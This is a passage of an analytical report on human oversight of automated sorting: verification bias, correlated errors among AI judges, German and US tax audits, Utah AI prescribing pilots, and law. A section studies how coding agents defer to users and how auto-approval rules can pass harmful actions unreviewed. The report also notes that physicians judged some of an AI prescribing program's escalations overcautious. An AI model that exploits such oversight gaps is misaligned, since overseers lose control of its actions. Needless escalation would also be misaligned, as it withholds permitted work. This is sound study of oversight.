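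There is good evidence that many of the decisions that left those patients untested were real errors, and not sound judgements based on what doctors could see at the bedside. Mullainathan and Obermeyer tried to exclude people too frail to benefit from treatment. They also used a natural experiment, in which some shifts tested more than others for reasons unrelated to the patients, and found that high-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested more did better. The outcomes and the shift comparison are essential to this evidence because a program trained only on tested patients can rank the untested ones backwards, as Schubert and colleagues found with electrocardiograms.

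The method works best when a missed case soon causes something unmistakable, as with heart attacks. But a wrongly approved visa or a wrongly rejected benefit claim may never lead to an event that appears in any register.

### Comparing cases on either side of the cut-off

If a program sends every case above a certain score to a person, the cases just above and just below that score should be nearly alike, so any jump in accuracy at the cut-off shows the effect of switching from program to person. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to systems that defer cases to people and tried it on seven deferral methods and five data sets.

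The method worked as intended on artificial data. When the program kept only 20% of the cases, people were about 36 percentage points less accurate than the program at the cut-off, which meant that it should have kept more. When the program kept a larger share, people became the more accurate of the two at the cut-off. The gap was close to zero where the combined system was most accurate. An organisation could use the gap to tell whether to move its cut-off, and in which direction.

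Real data gave weaker results. Many estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, partly because few test cases lie close to any cut-off. One of the clearer findings came from a hate speech data set. When one method automated 90% of posts, people were about 35 percentage points more accurate than the program at the boundary. That is a strong argument for sending more borderline posts to people, but it doesn't cover posts that the program was confidently wrong about, which are the routing errors a threshold can't catch.

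The comparison depends on accuracy changing smoothly around the cut-off, which researchers can disprove but not confirm. It also requires knowing the right answers for cases on both sides of the cut-off. Palomba and colleagues had these answers because they used research data sets. A working agency doesn't have them for its automated cases, so it would first need to audit the cases just below the cut-off or have reliable later outcomes for them.

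The comparison is simpler when the program's answers are also available for deferred cases, because an auditor can check the person and the program on the same case. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral raised accuracy by as much as 26 points for male patients, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. They concluded that deferral benefited men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because a gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The result also covers only the cases deferred to people.

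Palomba and colleagues mention earlier research that could estimate accuracy on cases the method would otherwise leave unseen, provided that the routing was partly random. They call that assumption impractical for deferral systems, but it looks less impractical in an office than in a mathematical model. Choosing one in a hundred automated cases at random and sending them to a person is enough to satisfy it, and Canada's visa service has sent one in ten.

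### AI as the second reader

Many organisations will want an AI system to do the checking, because it could examine all 8,000 automated cases for less than people would charge to check a few hundred. Its usefulness depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks.

A second look can be less independent of the first than it seems. The CDC calculated that if a laboratory misses 25% of abnormal smears, it will miss the same woman's disease three years in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), but noted that this assumes independent errors. The errors may not be independent if her abnormal cells are few and easy to overlook each year.

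AI systems can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The overlap was larger when the models came from the same developer or were built on the same base, and when they were individually more accurate. An organisation that uses the best available system to make decisions and the next best to audit them may therefore get a less independent audit than a weaker system would provide.

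Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem for panels of language models that judge other systems' output. Across ten judges, the average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21. That sounds low, but the usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For ten judges it gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. Adding judges hardly helps, because at this correlation even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

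Changing the type of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI, called a decision model, at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort settings. The pattern was much the same for a decision model from a second company. Some of these shared "errors" may be cases where the human graders disagreed, and the study can't separate that from shared training or a shared habit of reading instructions too literally. It also tested grading, not triage. Still, confident errors are the ones that end up in an automated lane, so auditors should worry most about this overlap.

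An AI auditor should be judged by how many of the first system's misses it catches, not by its overall accuracy. Suppose the auditor flags 30 of the 100 hard cases in the agency's automated lane, along with 158 easy ones. If people check the flagged files and the agency assumes the rest are easy, it will calculate that its rule catches 93% of hard cases, when the true figure is 80%.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For the automated lane, these examples have to include cases the first system got wrong, and the most dependable way to find those cases is to have people audit a random sample.

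The agency can then combine the two. The AI auditor reads all 8,000 files, and people examine all 188 that it flags, plus a random sample of 212 from the 7,812 that it passes. They would confirm 30 hard cases among the flagged files and expect to find about two in the sample, each representing about 37 hard cases among the passed files. This gives an estimate of 104 hard cases, close to the true 100, and people examine 400 files, the same number as before. If the auditor shared every one of the first system's errors, it would flag no hard cases, but the random sample of passed files would still give an unbiased estimate.

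## Random checks in tax administration: Germany and the United States

German law requires tax offices to audit a random sample of returns. Federal and state auditors have since reopened many of the files that tax officials were supposed to have examined in full, which provides a rare check on the officials' own work.

The 16 German states assess income tax with software they develop together. The program, called a risk management system, compares each return with the previous year's figures, data from employers and insurers, and set monetary limits. If nothing stands out, it can issue the tax assessment without any official reading the return. Otherwise it flags particular items, and an official is meant to check only those. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025), a guide by practising lawyers, therefore advises taxpayers to keep their figures consistent across filings.

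Bavaria had nearly 5.3 million tax returns to process in 2020, and 37.3% went through without a flag, according to the state audit office's annual report (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, *Jahresbericht 2022*, 2022). The share was 51% for employees and pensioners and 16.6% for people with business, farm or rental income. Berlin assessed 12% of its returns fully automatically for the 2017 tax year (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen Berlin, *Berichtsauftrag hinsichtlich Einzelplan 15*, 2019).

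Officials may already have worked on a tax return that the risk filter doesn't flag. Auditors for the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Arbeitsweise der Veranlagungsstellen für natürliche Personen* (2012) drew 700 unflagged returns at random and found that officials had already worked on 90% of them. Most of this work dealt with flags from an earlier program, but some officials had corrected obvious errors in advance so that the risk filter wouldn't interrupt them. Those returns then counted as ones the filter had classed as harmless.

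Officials also influence the filter by placing taxpayers in one of three risk classes, and the filter is more lenient for the lowest class. In Bavaria, the share of employees' returns in the lowest class ranged from 0 to 62.5% across work units. Of 88 taxpayers whose tax fraud investigations had recently ended, officials had put three in the highest class and five in the lowest. Officials in Rhineland-Palatinate rarely changed a class once it was set. Reviews led to a change in 102 of 1,906 assessments, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021).

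### What section 88(5) requires

Since 2017, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has set four minimum conditions for such a system. According to the English text on LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021), the system must ensure that "a sufficient number of cases" are selected at random for comprehensive review by officials. Officials must also examine the cases the system flags and be able to select any other case for full examination. The system must be reviewed regularly to check whether it is meeting its objectives. The tax authorities may keep the details secret where publishing them could undermine lawful and uniform taxation.

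The law doesn't define "sufficient", "comprehensive" or "regular". While the bill was in draft, the federal audit office asked for fixed review intervals and criteria for judging the system, but the finance ministry did not adopt the proposal (Bundesrechnungshof, *Bericht an den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*, 2015). In practice, the states select about 2% of returns at random, regardless of apparent risk.

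Unlike Canada's check on automatic visa approvals, the German sample includes both flagged and unflagged cases, so it could provide the missed share as well as the lane error rate.

Berlin's finance department says the random check is meant to test the quality of the system and to keep taxpayers from predicting whose return an official will examine. A superficial check can't test the system's quality, but it can still serve the second purpose as long as taxpayers don't know it is superficial.

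### Errors in returns that nobody flagged

The federal auditors had looked into the automated processing of tax returns before the law existed. For the Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012), they visited seven tax offices and examined employees' work-related deductions for 2009. They checked commuting distances with a route planner, which the filter didn't do.

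| Deduction | Claims the filter passed | Doubtful, among those passed | Average doubtful amount | Mishandled by officials, among those flagged | Average doubtful amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 76% | 52% | €333 | 60% | €630 |
| Work equipment and other costs | 85% | 60% | €155 | 68% | €605 |
| Second household | 21% | 100% | €591 | 39% | €1,530 |
| Meals away from home | 43% | 34% | €361 | 36% | €1,233 |

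The amounts are deductions, so the tax at stake was smaller. The filter sent the larger problems to people, since the doubtful amounts were roughly two to four times as high among flagged claims. But officials mishandled between a third and two thirds of the flagged claims, so hard cases did not always get the examination they needed.

Mistakes also lasted because the filter treated any amount accepted one year as verified and compared the next year's claim with it. If the tax office accepted an inflated commuting claim once, the taxpayer could repeat it without standing out.

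The filter could handle at most seven rental properties per return. Auditors at the Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg later found clearly more errors where officials had to process rental income without it, and took this as a sign that the system basically works. They may be right, but returns with more than seven properties are probably also more complicated, which could explain some of the extra errors.

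### A full examination in name

The most detailed study of the random check itself is *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the court of audit of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz). Its auditors visited four tax offices and examined 1,164 assessments of 468 taxpayers, including 488 assessments that the system had randomly selected for full examination.

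They found defects in 293 of the 488, or 60%. A defect could be a legal mistake that might affect the tax, or a failure to establish the facts. The offices had set the tax too low by a total of more than €184,000 in some cases and too high by a total of almost €9,000 in others, a net loss of over €175,000. The offices had also not adequately checked other income and deduction items worth nearly €2.1 million.

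The loss comes to about €360 per random assessment. This figure can't be scaled up to the state's 1.3 million assessments a year, because the auditors visited only four offices and often looked at several years of the same person's returns. The more damaging finding was that officials had examined the random cases no more broadly or deeply than ordinary ones, where they only had to deal with the flags. They took steps to establish the facts in only one in five random cases, and skipped simple checks, such as the distance from home to work, even when a claim looked doubtful.

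A likely explanation is that the random check asks officials to go against habits they learn in the rest of their work. They are usually supposed to trust the filter and look only at what it flags. In a random check, they are supposed to search the whole return, even when the lack of flags suggests that there is nothing to find. (Canada's visa officers don't get that hint, because their check hides the model's answer.) Taxpayers no longer send most receipts with their returns, so a thorough search means writing to the taxpayer and waiting for a reply. If the search finds nothing, its only effect for the official is a delay in their other work.

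Vague instructions probably contributed too. In 2012, the Bundesrechnungshof found that some offices told staff to examine random cases intensively, while others told them to check only whether the claims were plausible. Bavaria's instructions called for a comprehensive examination but let officials decide its extent, partly on grounds of economy. The audits can't separate the effects of habit, workload and unclear rules.

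### How a shallow check flatters the filter

Working groups of the federal and state governments use data from the states to decide which flags to improve and which undetected risks to cover. In Rhineland-Palatinate, most of the analyses behind these data concerned the random cases. The auditors therefore concluded that national decisions were not based on reliable data.

One of the analyses compares the corrections officials made with the flags the filter had raised. Suppose 1,000 random returns contain 300 errors, of which the filter flagged 200, or 67%. Officials who mostly follow the flags might find 160 of the 200 flagged errors but only 10 of the 100 it missed. The tax administration would then calculate that the filter caught 160 of 170 errors, or 94%.

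The returns were selected at random, but the results still suffer from verification bias because officials looked mainly at the items in each return that the filter had already marked. A larger sample would make the administration more confident in the 94% figure without correcting this bias.

Poor records made the problem worse. In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, the offices had not entered the taxpayer's figures correctly, often because a figure was in the wrong field. The state tax office also relied mainly on the average extra tax from random cases, which doesn't show why an official changed an assessment or what the filter should have flagged.

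The tax office replied that most of the cases predated new training, and that a higher rate of corrections already showed improvement. Officials may have been checking more closely, but the higher rate doesn't show this by itself, because taxpayers may also have made more errors. The office agreed to review its instructions but rejected the proposal that section heads sign off random cases, saying this didn't fit a national scheme then in preparation. It also disagreed that its analyses were inadequate. When the audit court published its findings, its demands for precise rules, more involvement by section heads and detailed study of individual cases were still unresolved.

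### Bavaria tries training again

The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof reached much the same conclusion in 2022, partly from inspections that the state's own tax office had carried out.

| Who re-examined the random cases | Cases | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Federal auditors, 2009 returns | 2% of the files seen at seven offices | 79% |
| Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors | 488 | 60% |
| Bavaria's tax office, 2018–2020 | 349 | 34% |
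| Bavaria's auditors | 20 | 80% |

These figures don't show which state did best, because each group of reviewers defined a fault differently. The 20 Bavarian cases also came from an audit that covered only the deduction for supporting relatives. But even the lowest figure, from the tax administration's review of its own staff, is too high to treat the officials' answers as correct.

Bavaria's auditors said that attempts to raise officials' awareness had failed. They recommended considering quality assurance teams like those in some offices in North Rhine-Westphalia, where a second person reviews the random cases. According to the national working group, these teams examined the cases thoroughly and made useful suggestions for adjusting the filter. The auditors also found that the administration did not record how much extra tax each flag led to, although software to do most of this had been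 planned since at least 2015. They concluded that the evaluation did not meet the legal conditions for running the system.

Bavaria's finance ministry said the states were already evaluating and improving the system continuously, but promised to consider the teams. According to the audit office's follow-up, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the ministry decided against them in November 2022 because there was no evidence across the states that they improved quality. The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so nobody could have expected evidence from several states.

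The state parliament's budget committee asked for concrete measures. In November 2024 the ministry reported that, to raise awareness, it had covered the subject at a conference for managers and in training courses. It had also begun to examine whether it could compare the effects of two of the risk classes. The auditors then declared their concerns largely met and closed the matter by June 2025 without publishing a new error rate. Three years earlier, they had called awareness-raising a failure. It may have worked this time, but only another re-examination of random cases could show that.

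### Random audits at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), America's federal tax agency, also selects returns at random through its National Research Program. Examiners check these returns more thoroughly than they would in an ordinary audit. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formulas it uses to pick returns for ordinary audits.

In the early 2010s the American program covered about 14,000 individual returns a year, or roughly one in 10,000. Rhineland-Palatinate, a state of about four million people, would select around 26,000 a year at its 2% rate. The American sample is still more informative because of what the examiners do with each return.

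The IRS raises its estimates of unpaid tax to allow for income its examiners missed, partly by comparing how much different examiners find on similar returns. But Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues showed in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021) that the random audits miss much of the evasion by the very rich, who may use offshore accounts or complex business structures.

### Who gets audited

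The IRS had examined a random group of taxpayers, and researchers could use the results to judge how it chose which other taxpayers to audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The range is wide because the agency doesn't record race, so the researchers had to use probabilities based on names and neighbourhoods.

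Much of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. The IRS audits many of these claims by post, which is cheap. Black claimants were much more likely to be selected for audit than other claimants, although nobody at the IRS was selecting returns by race.

Ordinary audits can't show whether that difference was justified, because they cover only the returns the IRS chose to examine. The random audits let the researchers estimate what the IRS would have found in other returns and test other selection rules. If the IRS had selected the returns with the most unpaid tax, it would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. Selecting returns for wrongly claimed credits, or for the likelihood of an error of any size, tended to produce the gap. The disparity therefore depended more on what the agency had decided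 to look for than on how accurately its formulas found it.

Trying to catch wrongly paid credits is reasonable, and audits by post cost far less than audits of a business owner's accounts. But the government loses as much from a dollar of unpaid tax as from a dollar of credit paid in error.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at a disproportionate rate. That September he said the IRS would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the earned income tax credit and several other credits.

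### When nobody wants a second look

A taxpayer who overstates their commute on a tax return that no one examines saves money and, like an ineligible visitor whom Canada's model approves, won't complain. Other taxpayers bear the cost, but they can't see the return.

In the second-household claims that the filter had passed, however, the Bundesrechnungshof found that the tax offices had, on balance, allowed too little. One person had sent in receipts for a second household but forgotten to claim for it, and the filter did not flag the omission. People like this would benefit from an examination, but they don't know they have anything to complain about.

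German tax offices can keep an assessment open for a later audit, and usually do so for businesses, according to *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). A wrongly sorted case can therefore still be corrected, but only if an official decides to look at it again.

In the United States, the people whom the selection rules treated worst at least knew that the IRS was auditing them. They couldn't know that it audited people like them several times as often as others, because a letter about one return doesn't show audit rates.

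Because there are so few complaints to go by, the quality of the random check matters more in tax than in most other fields. Section 88(5) ensures that cases are drawn, which software can do unaided. The law leaves the examination, which takes officials' time, to the same offices that adopted the filter to save that time. A tax office can truthfully report that it selected 2% of returns for comprehensive review even if officials fully reviewed hardly any of them. The office could then mistake the results for an estimate of what its filter missed, a mistake it could not make if it had no random check at all.

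## Which oversight designs hold up when the sorting is unreliable

Germany's random check was meant to find what the tax filter missed, but officials mostly examined what the filter had already flagged. Organisations can use other safeguards, which differ most in what happens to a hard case that the program rates as easy with high confidence.

The agency in the earlier examples had 8,000 cases in its automated lane, and 100 of them were hard. The program scored 64 of the hard cases close to the cut-off and rated the other 36 as clearly easy. The table shows how many cases from each group five designs would recover, assuming people recognise every hard case they read.

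| Design | Extra files people read | Recovered near the cut-off (of 64) | Confident errors recovered (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter confidence threshold | 800 | 64 | 0 |
| Fixed exclusion for one trait | 800 | 0 | 12 |
| No automatic refusals | 2,000 | 16 | 9 |
| Human review on request | Depends on who asks | 1 to 38 | 1 to 22 |
| Staged release, ending in a random 10% check | 800 | 6 | 4 |

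In the first row, people read the 800 cases nearest the cut-off. In the second, they read 800 others that share a trait, such as an unusual type of document, and these happen to include 12 of the 36. The third row is based on the assumption that the program refuses to answer a quarter of the cases it would otherwise have answered in each group, and that those cases go to a person. The range in the fourth row comes from the earlier comparison between a clinic, where 2% of misrouted people came back, and a shop, where 60% complained.

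With 800 files reviewed under each design, the stricter threshold recovers 64 hard cases and the random check about 10. An agency that only wanted to fix as many errors as possible would choose the threshold, but staff reading the files it selects could not tell that another 36 hard cases exist. The random check recovers only about four of those 36, which is enough to show that something is wrong in the part of the lane that everyone trusts.

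A fixed exclusion works however confident the program is. The Californian emergency departments' heart attack protocol was similar, getting patients a rapid electrocardiogram even when the nurse had rated them too low. NICE also requires a professional to review DERM's result for patients with black or brown skin. But somebody has to know in advance which traits should exclude a case, and staff have to record them correctly. Britain's asylum fast track excluded torture survivors, but few of them mentioned torture at the screening interview.

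When a program is barred from refusing applications automatically, as in Canada's visa system, its confident errors favour the applicant. That protects applicants as long as a wrong approval can't hurt them, which is true of most visas but not of medicines. In skin cancer, the safe answer is a referral, so the equivalent rule would let DERM refer patients to a dermatologist but never discharge them, which would save dermatologists very little time.

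Review on request depends on the affected person noticing the error. If DERM labels a patient's melanoma benign, the patient is unlikely to ask for a second opinion because the result is reassuring.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In a staged release, people check everything at first, then check less as good results accumulate. Utah started a pilot of this kind in October 2026 with Nolla Health, a company whose app prescribes acne treatment. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate. The pilot combines staged release with fixed exclusions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and that the pilot excludes severe acne.

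For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly review of a sample in the last. The company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), says two physicians independently approve each early prescription. It also says physicians in the last stage review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

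Even if the physicians found no errors, by the rule of three their results would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% after 100 cases and about 0.6% after 500. If the app then treated 10,000 people, those rates would mean up to about 300 wrong prescriptions after the first stage and 60 after the second.

| True rate of the error or harm | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
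|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Five hundred cases without an error are therefore good evidence against common mistakes but almost no evidence about rare ones, and serious harm from an acne cream is presumably rare. The evidence is weaker still for small groups. If 25 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11% for that group.

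The company needs 95% agreement to advance, which allows five disagreements in the first 100 patients. Software with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass that test about 18% of the time. Nolla says agreement has been above 96% so far. But agreement doesn't prove that a prescription was right. If the reviewing physicians have only the scan and the answers that the software used, they may miss the same things, such as a medicine the patient forgot to mention.

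When, and whether, a physician can catch a confident error depends on the stage. For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop the prescription. For the next 400, a physician can catch the error within days, when the patient may already be using the cream. After that, if the sample is 10%, nine in ten patients with such an error will get no review unless they have a side effect, the software escalates the case, or they contact a physician, which the app lets them do for free. The last stage is therefore mostly review on request, with a small audit. This is probably acceptable for mild acne, because patients can see whether their skin is getting worse.

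The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from certain state rules for twelve months without vouching for its software. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the AI's output causes. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, which leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needed federal review.

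### What the first stage of an earlier pilot found

Nolla has no published results yet, but an older Utah pilot does. Since January 2026, a program made by Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests for about 190 common drugs. It either recommends renewal or passes the request to a physician. In the first phase, physicians also review every renewal it recommends.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed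 the cases where the first wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

Because physicians reviewed both groups, the missed share can be roughly estimated from these figures, which is rare for a system of this kind. Of every 1,000 requests, the program would recommend about 720 for renewal and escalate the other 280. About 193 of those escalated requests actually needed a physician.

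| Whose judgment counts | Recommended renewals that needed more | Lane error rate | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first physician | 65 of 720 | 9% | 25% (65 of 258) |
| Either physician | 22 of 720 | 3% | 10% (22 of 215) |

The second row is more favorable partly because of how the review worked. The second physician could clear a case the first had doubted, but apparently nobody rechecked the renewals the first had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

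Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians found overcautious. That would save work, but the system would also approve some requests that need a physician. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious, and seven months after launch the pilot was still in its first phase. The office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents in about the first three months.

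How much the first phase can prove depends on whether the company counts reviewed cases in total or by drug class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class. If the total is 250 patients, that is little more than one per drug, and a flawless result for blood pressure tablets would be no evidence about antidepressants.

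The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterward, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription often requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. This addresses the board's concern for the first phase but not for the later ones, when the company plans to check 10% of cases and then a random sample.

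Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic hopes to add more drugs. Each new drug, like each software update, brings cases that the earlier reviews didn't cover, so the staged checks would have to start again for them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a requirement worth copying: monthly reports of how often physicians agree with the program's denials as well as its approvals. An agency that gets only the figure for approvals can't work out what share of the cases that should have been denied were approved.

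### AI agents that decide when to ask

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. At each step, it chooses whether to continue or to defer, which means stopping to ask a person.

In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the main findings. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, but even they left more than 90% of steps alone, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

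Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since people who had simply stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. The default settings may also explain part of the change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so users who want the agent to work more independently have to switch this off, and they do so as they get used to the product.

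On the most complex goals, the agent stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. The first and third kinds, nearly half of all stops, concerned what the user wanted. An agent that is good at asking about that can still be poor at recognising when it is about to do damage.

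Like a coverage figure, these percentages don't measure how many of the steps that needed a person got one. To find that out, Anthropic would need people to examine a random sample of the steps where the agent didn't stop and the user didn't interrupt. The figures also describe the models of early 2026, and newer models may ask more or less often.

In Anthropic's data from businesses that build on its models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The gap is understandable because people don't want to approve hundreds of actions one at a time, but small risks add up over a long task. If each of 200 steps has a one in 1,000 chance of a confident, harmful mistake, about 18% of such tasks will contain at least one.

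Asking people to approve every step doesn't solve the sorting problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. One response is to approve low-risk actions automatically and ask only about the rest. This should make each remaining request more noticeable, but it introduces another sorting rule. If that rule classes a harmful action as low-risk, the action will go ahead without a request, so developers need to audit automatically approved actions as they would any other automated cases.

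Users who watch an agent have an advantage over most people in an automated lane because they can often see the result within minutes. A programmer notices when the code no longer runs, but a mistake that leaves it running, such as a subtle security flaw, can go unnoticed, like a melanoma that DERM has cleared.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

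These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act does cover the sorting step in some fields. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that help authorities examine visa and asylum applications. Tax assessment isn't on the list, so the German risk filter probably falls outside it. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk. A provider might try to claim this exemption for a routing rule. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a program that rates visa applicants from their personal data is likely to count as profiling.

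Even where Article 14 applies, it generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they look at each case. An office could train its staff well, give them the power to reverse any result, and still have nobody open the files that the program classifies as easy with high confidence.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result when it allows a solely automated decision under a contract or with consent. The SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 to some scores, but a rating that affects only the length of the queue is harder to bring within it.

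Britain loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. These rules probably don't cover the CARS tool for visitor visas, because an officer decides each application, even though the tool's rating affects how closely the officer examines it.

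Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, sets its requirements by level of impact. A system can decide without direct human involvement at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. The visitor visa triage is at level 2, so the directive doesn't require an officer to check its automatic eligibility approvals. The directive also covers assessments related to a decision, which could include much sorting, but the immigration department treats its study permit triage as exempt from the impact assessment.

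| Rule | Does it reach the sorting step? | What it does for a confident error |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for listed uses such as emergency triage and visas | Gives staff the means to reverse it, if they notice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the sorting largely settles the outcome | Lets the person ask for a human |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Mainly where no person is meaningfully involved in the decision | Lets the person ask for a human |
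| Canada's directive | Partly, depending on how the department classifies the tool | Requires a human final decision only at levels 3 and 4 |
| German Fiscal Code, section 88(5) | Yes | Requires officials to examine some random cases in full |

The British and EU data protection rules mostly guarantee review on request. This helps someone who knows they were refused a loan, but it does little for someone a program has wrongly cleared, because they have no refusal to contest. Of the laws in the table, only the German one requires people to review cases that neither the program nor the taxpayer has flagged.

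### When deferral is better than checking everything

An alternative to all these designs is to have people review every case. The strongest argument against this is that people have limited attention, so reviewing every case makes each review worse.

Suppose the agency's staff have time to study 2,000 files properly or to skim all 10,000. When they study a file, they recognise 95% of hard cases. The routing rule sends them 400 of the 500 hard cases, so they recognise 380, or 76% of the total. Skimming everything would beat this only if staff could recognise more than 76% of hard cases in a fifth of the time. In general, deferral finds more hard cases when

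(1 − missed share) × detection with full attention > detection when hurried

Sorting may also make reviewers better at their work. People usually miss fewer targets when targets are common, though this was not so in the galaxy experiment, and hard cases make up 20% of the cases sent to reviewers but only 5% of the whole caseload.

The result depends heavily on the share of hard cases the rule misses. If it misses half, as the Swedish trauma criteria did, staff who study the other half with 95% accuracy will find only about 48% of all hard cases. A quick check of every case might well find more. An agency that has never measured this share therefore can't use this argument to justify deferral, however busy its staff are.

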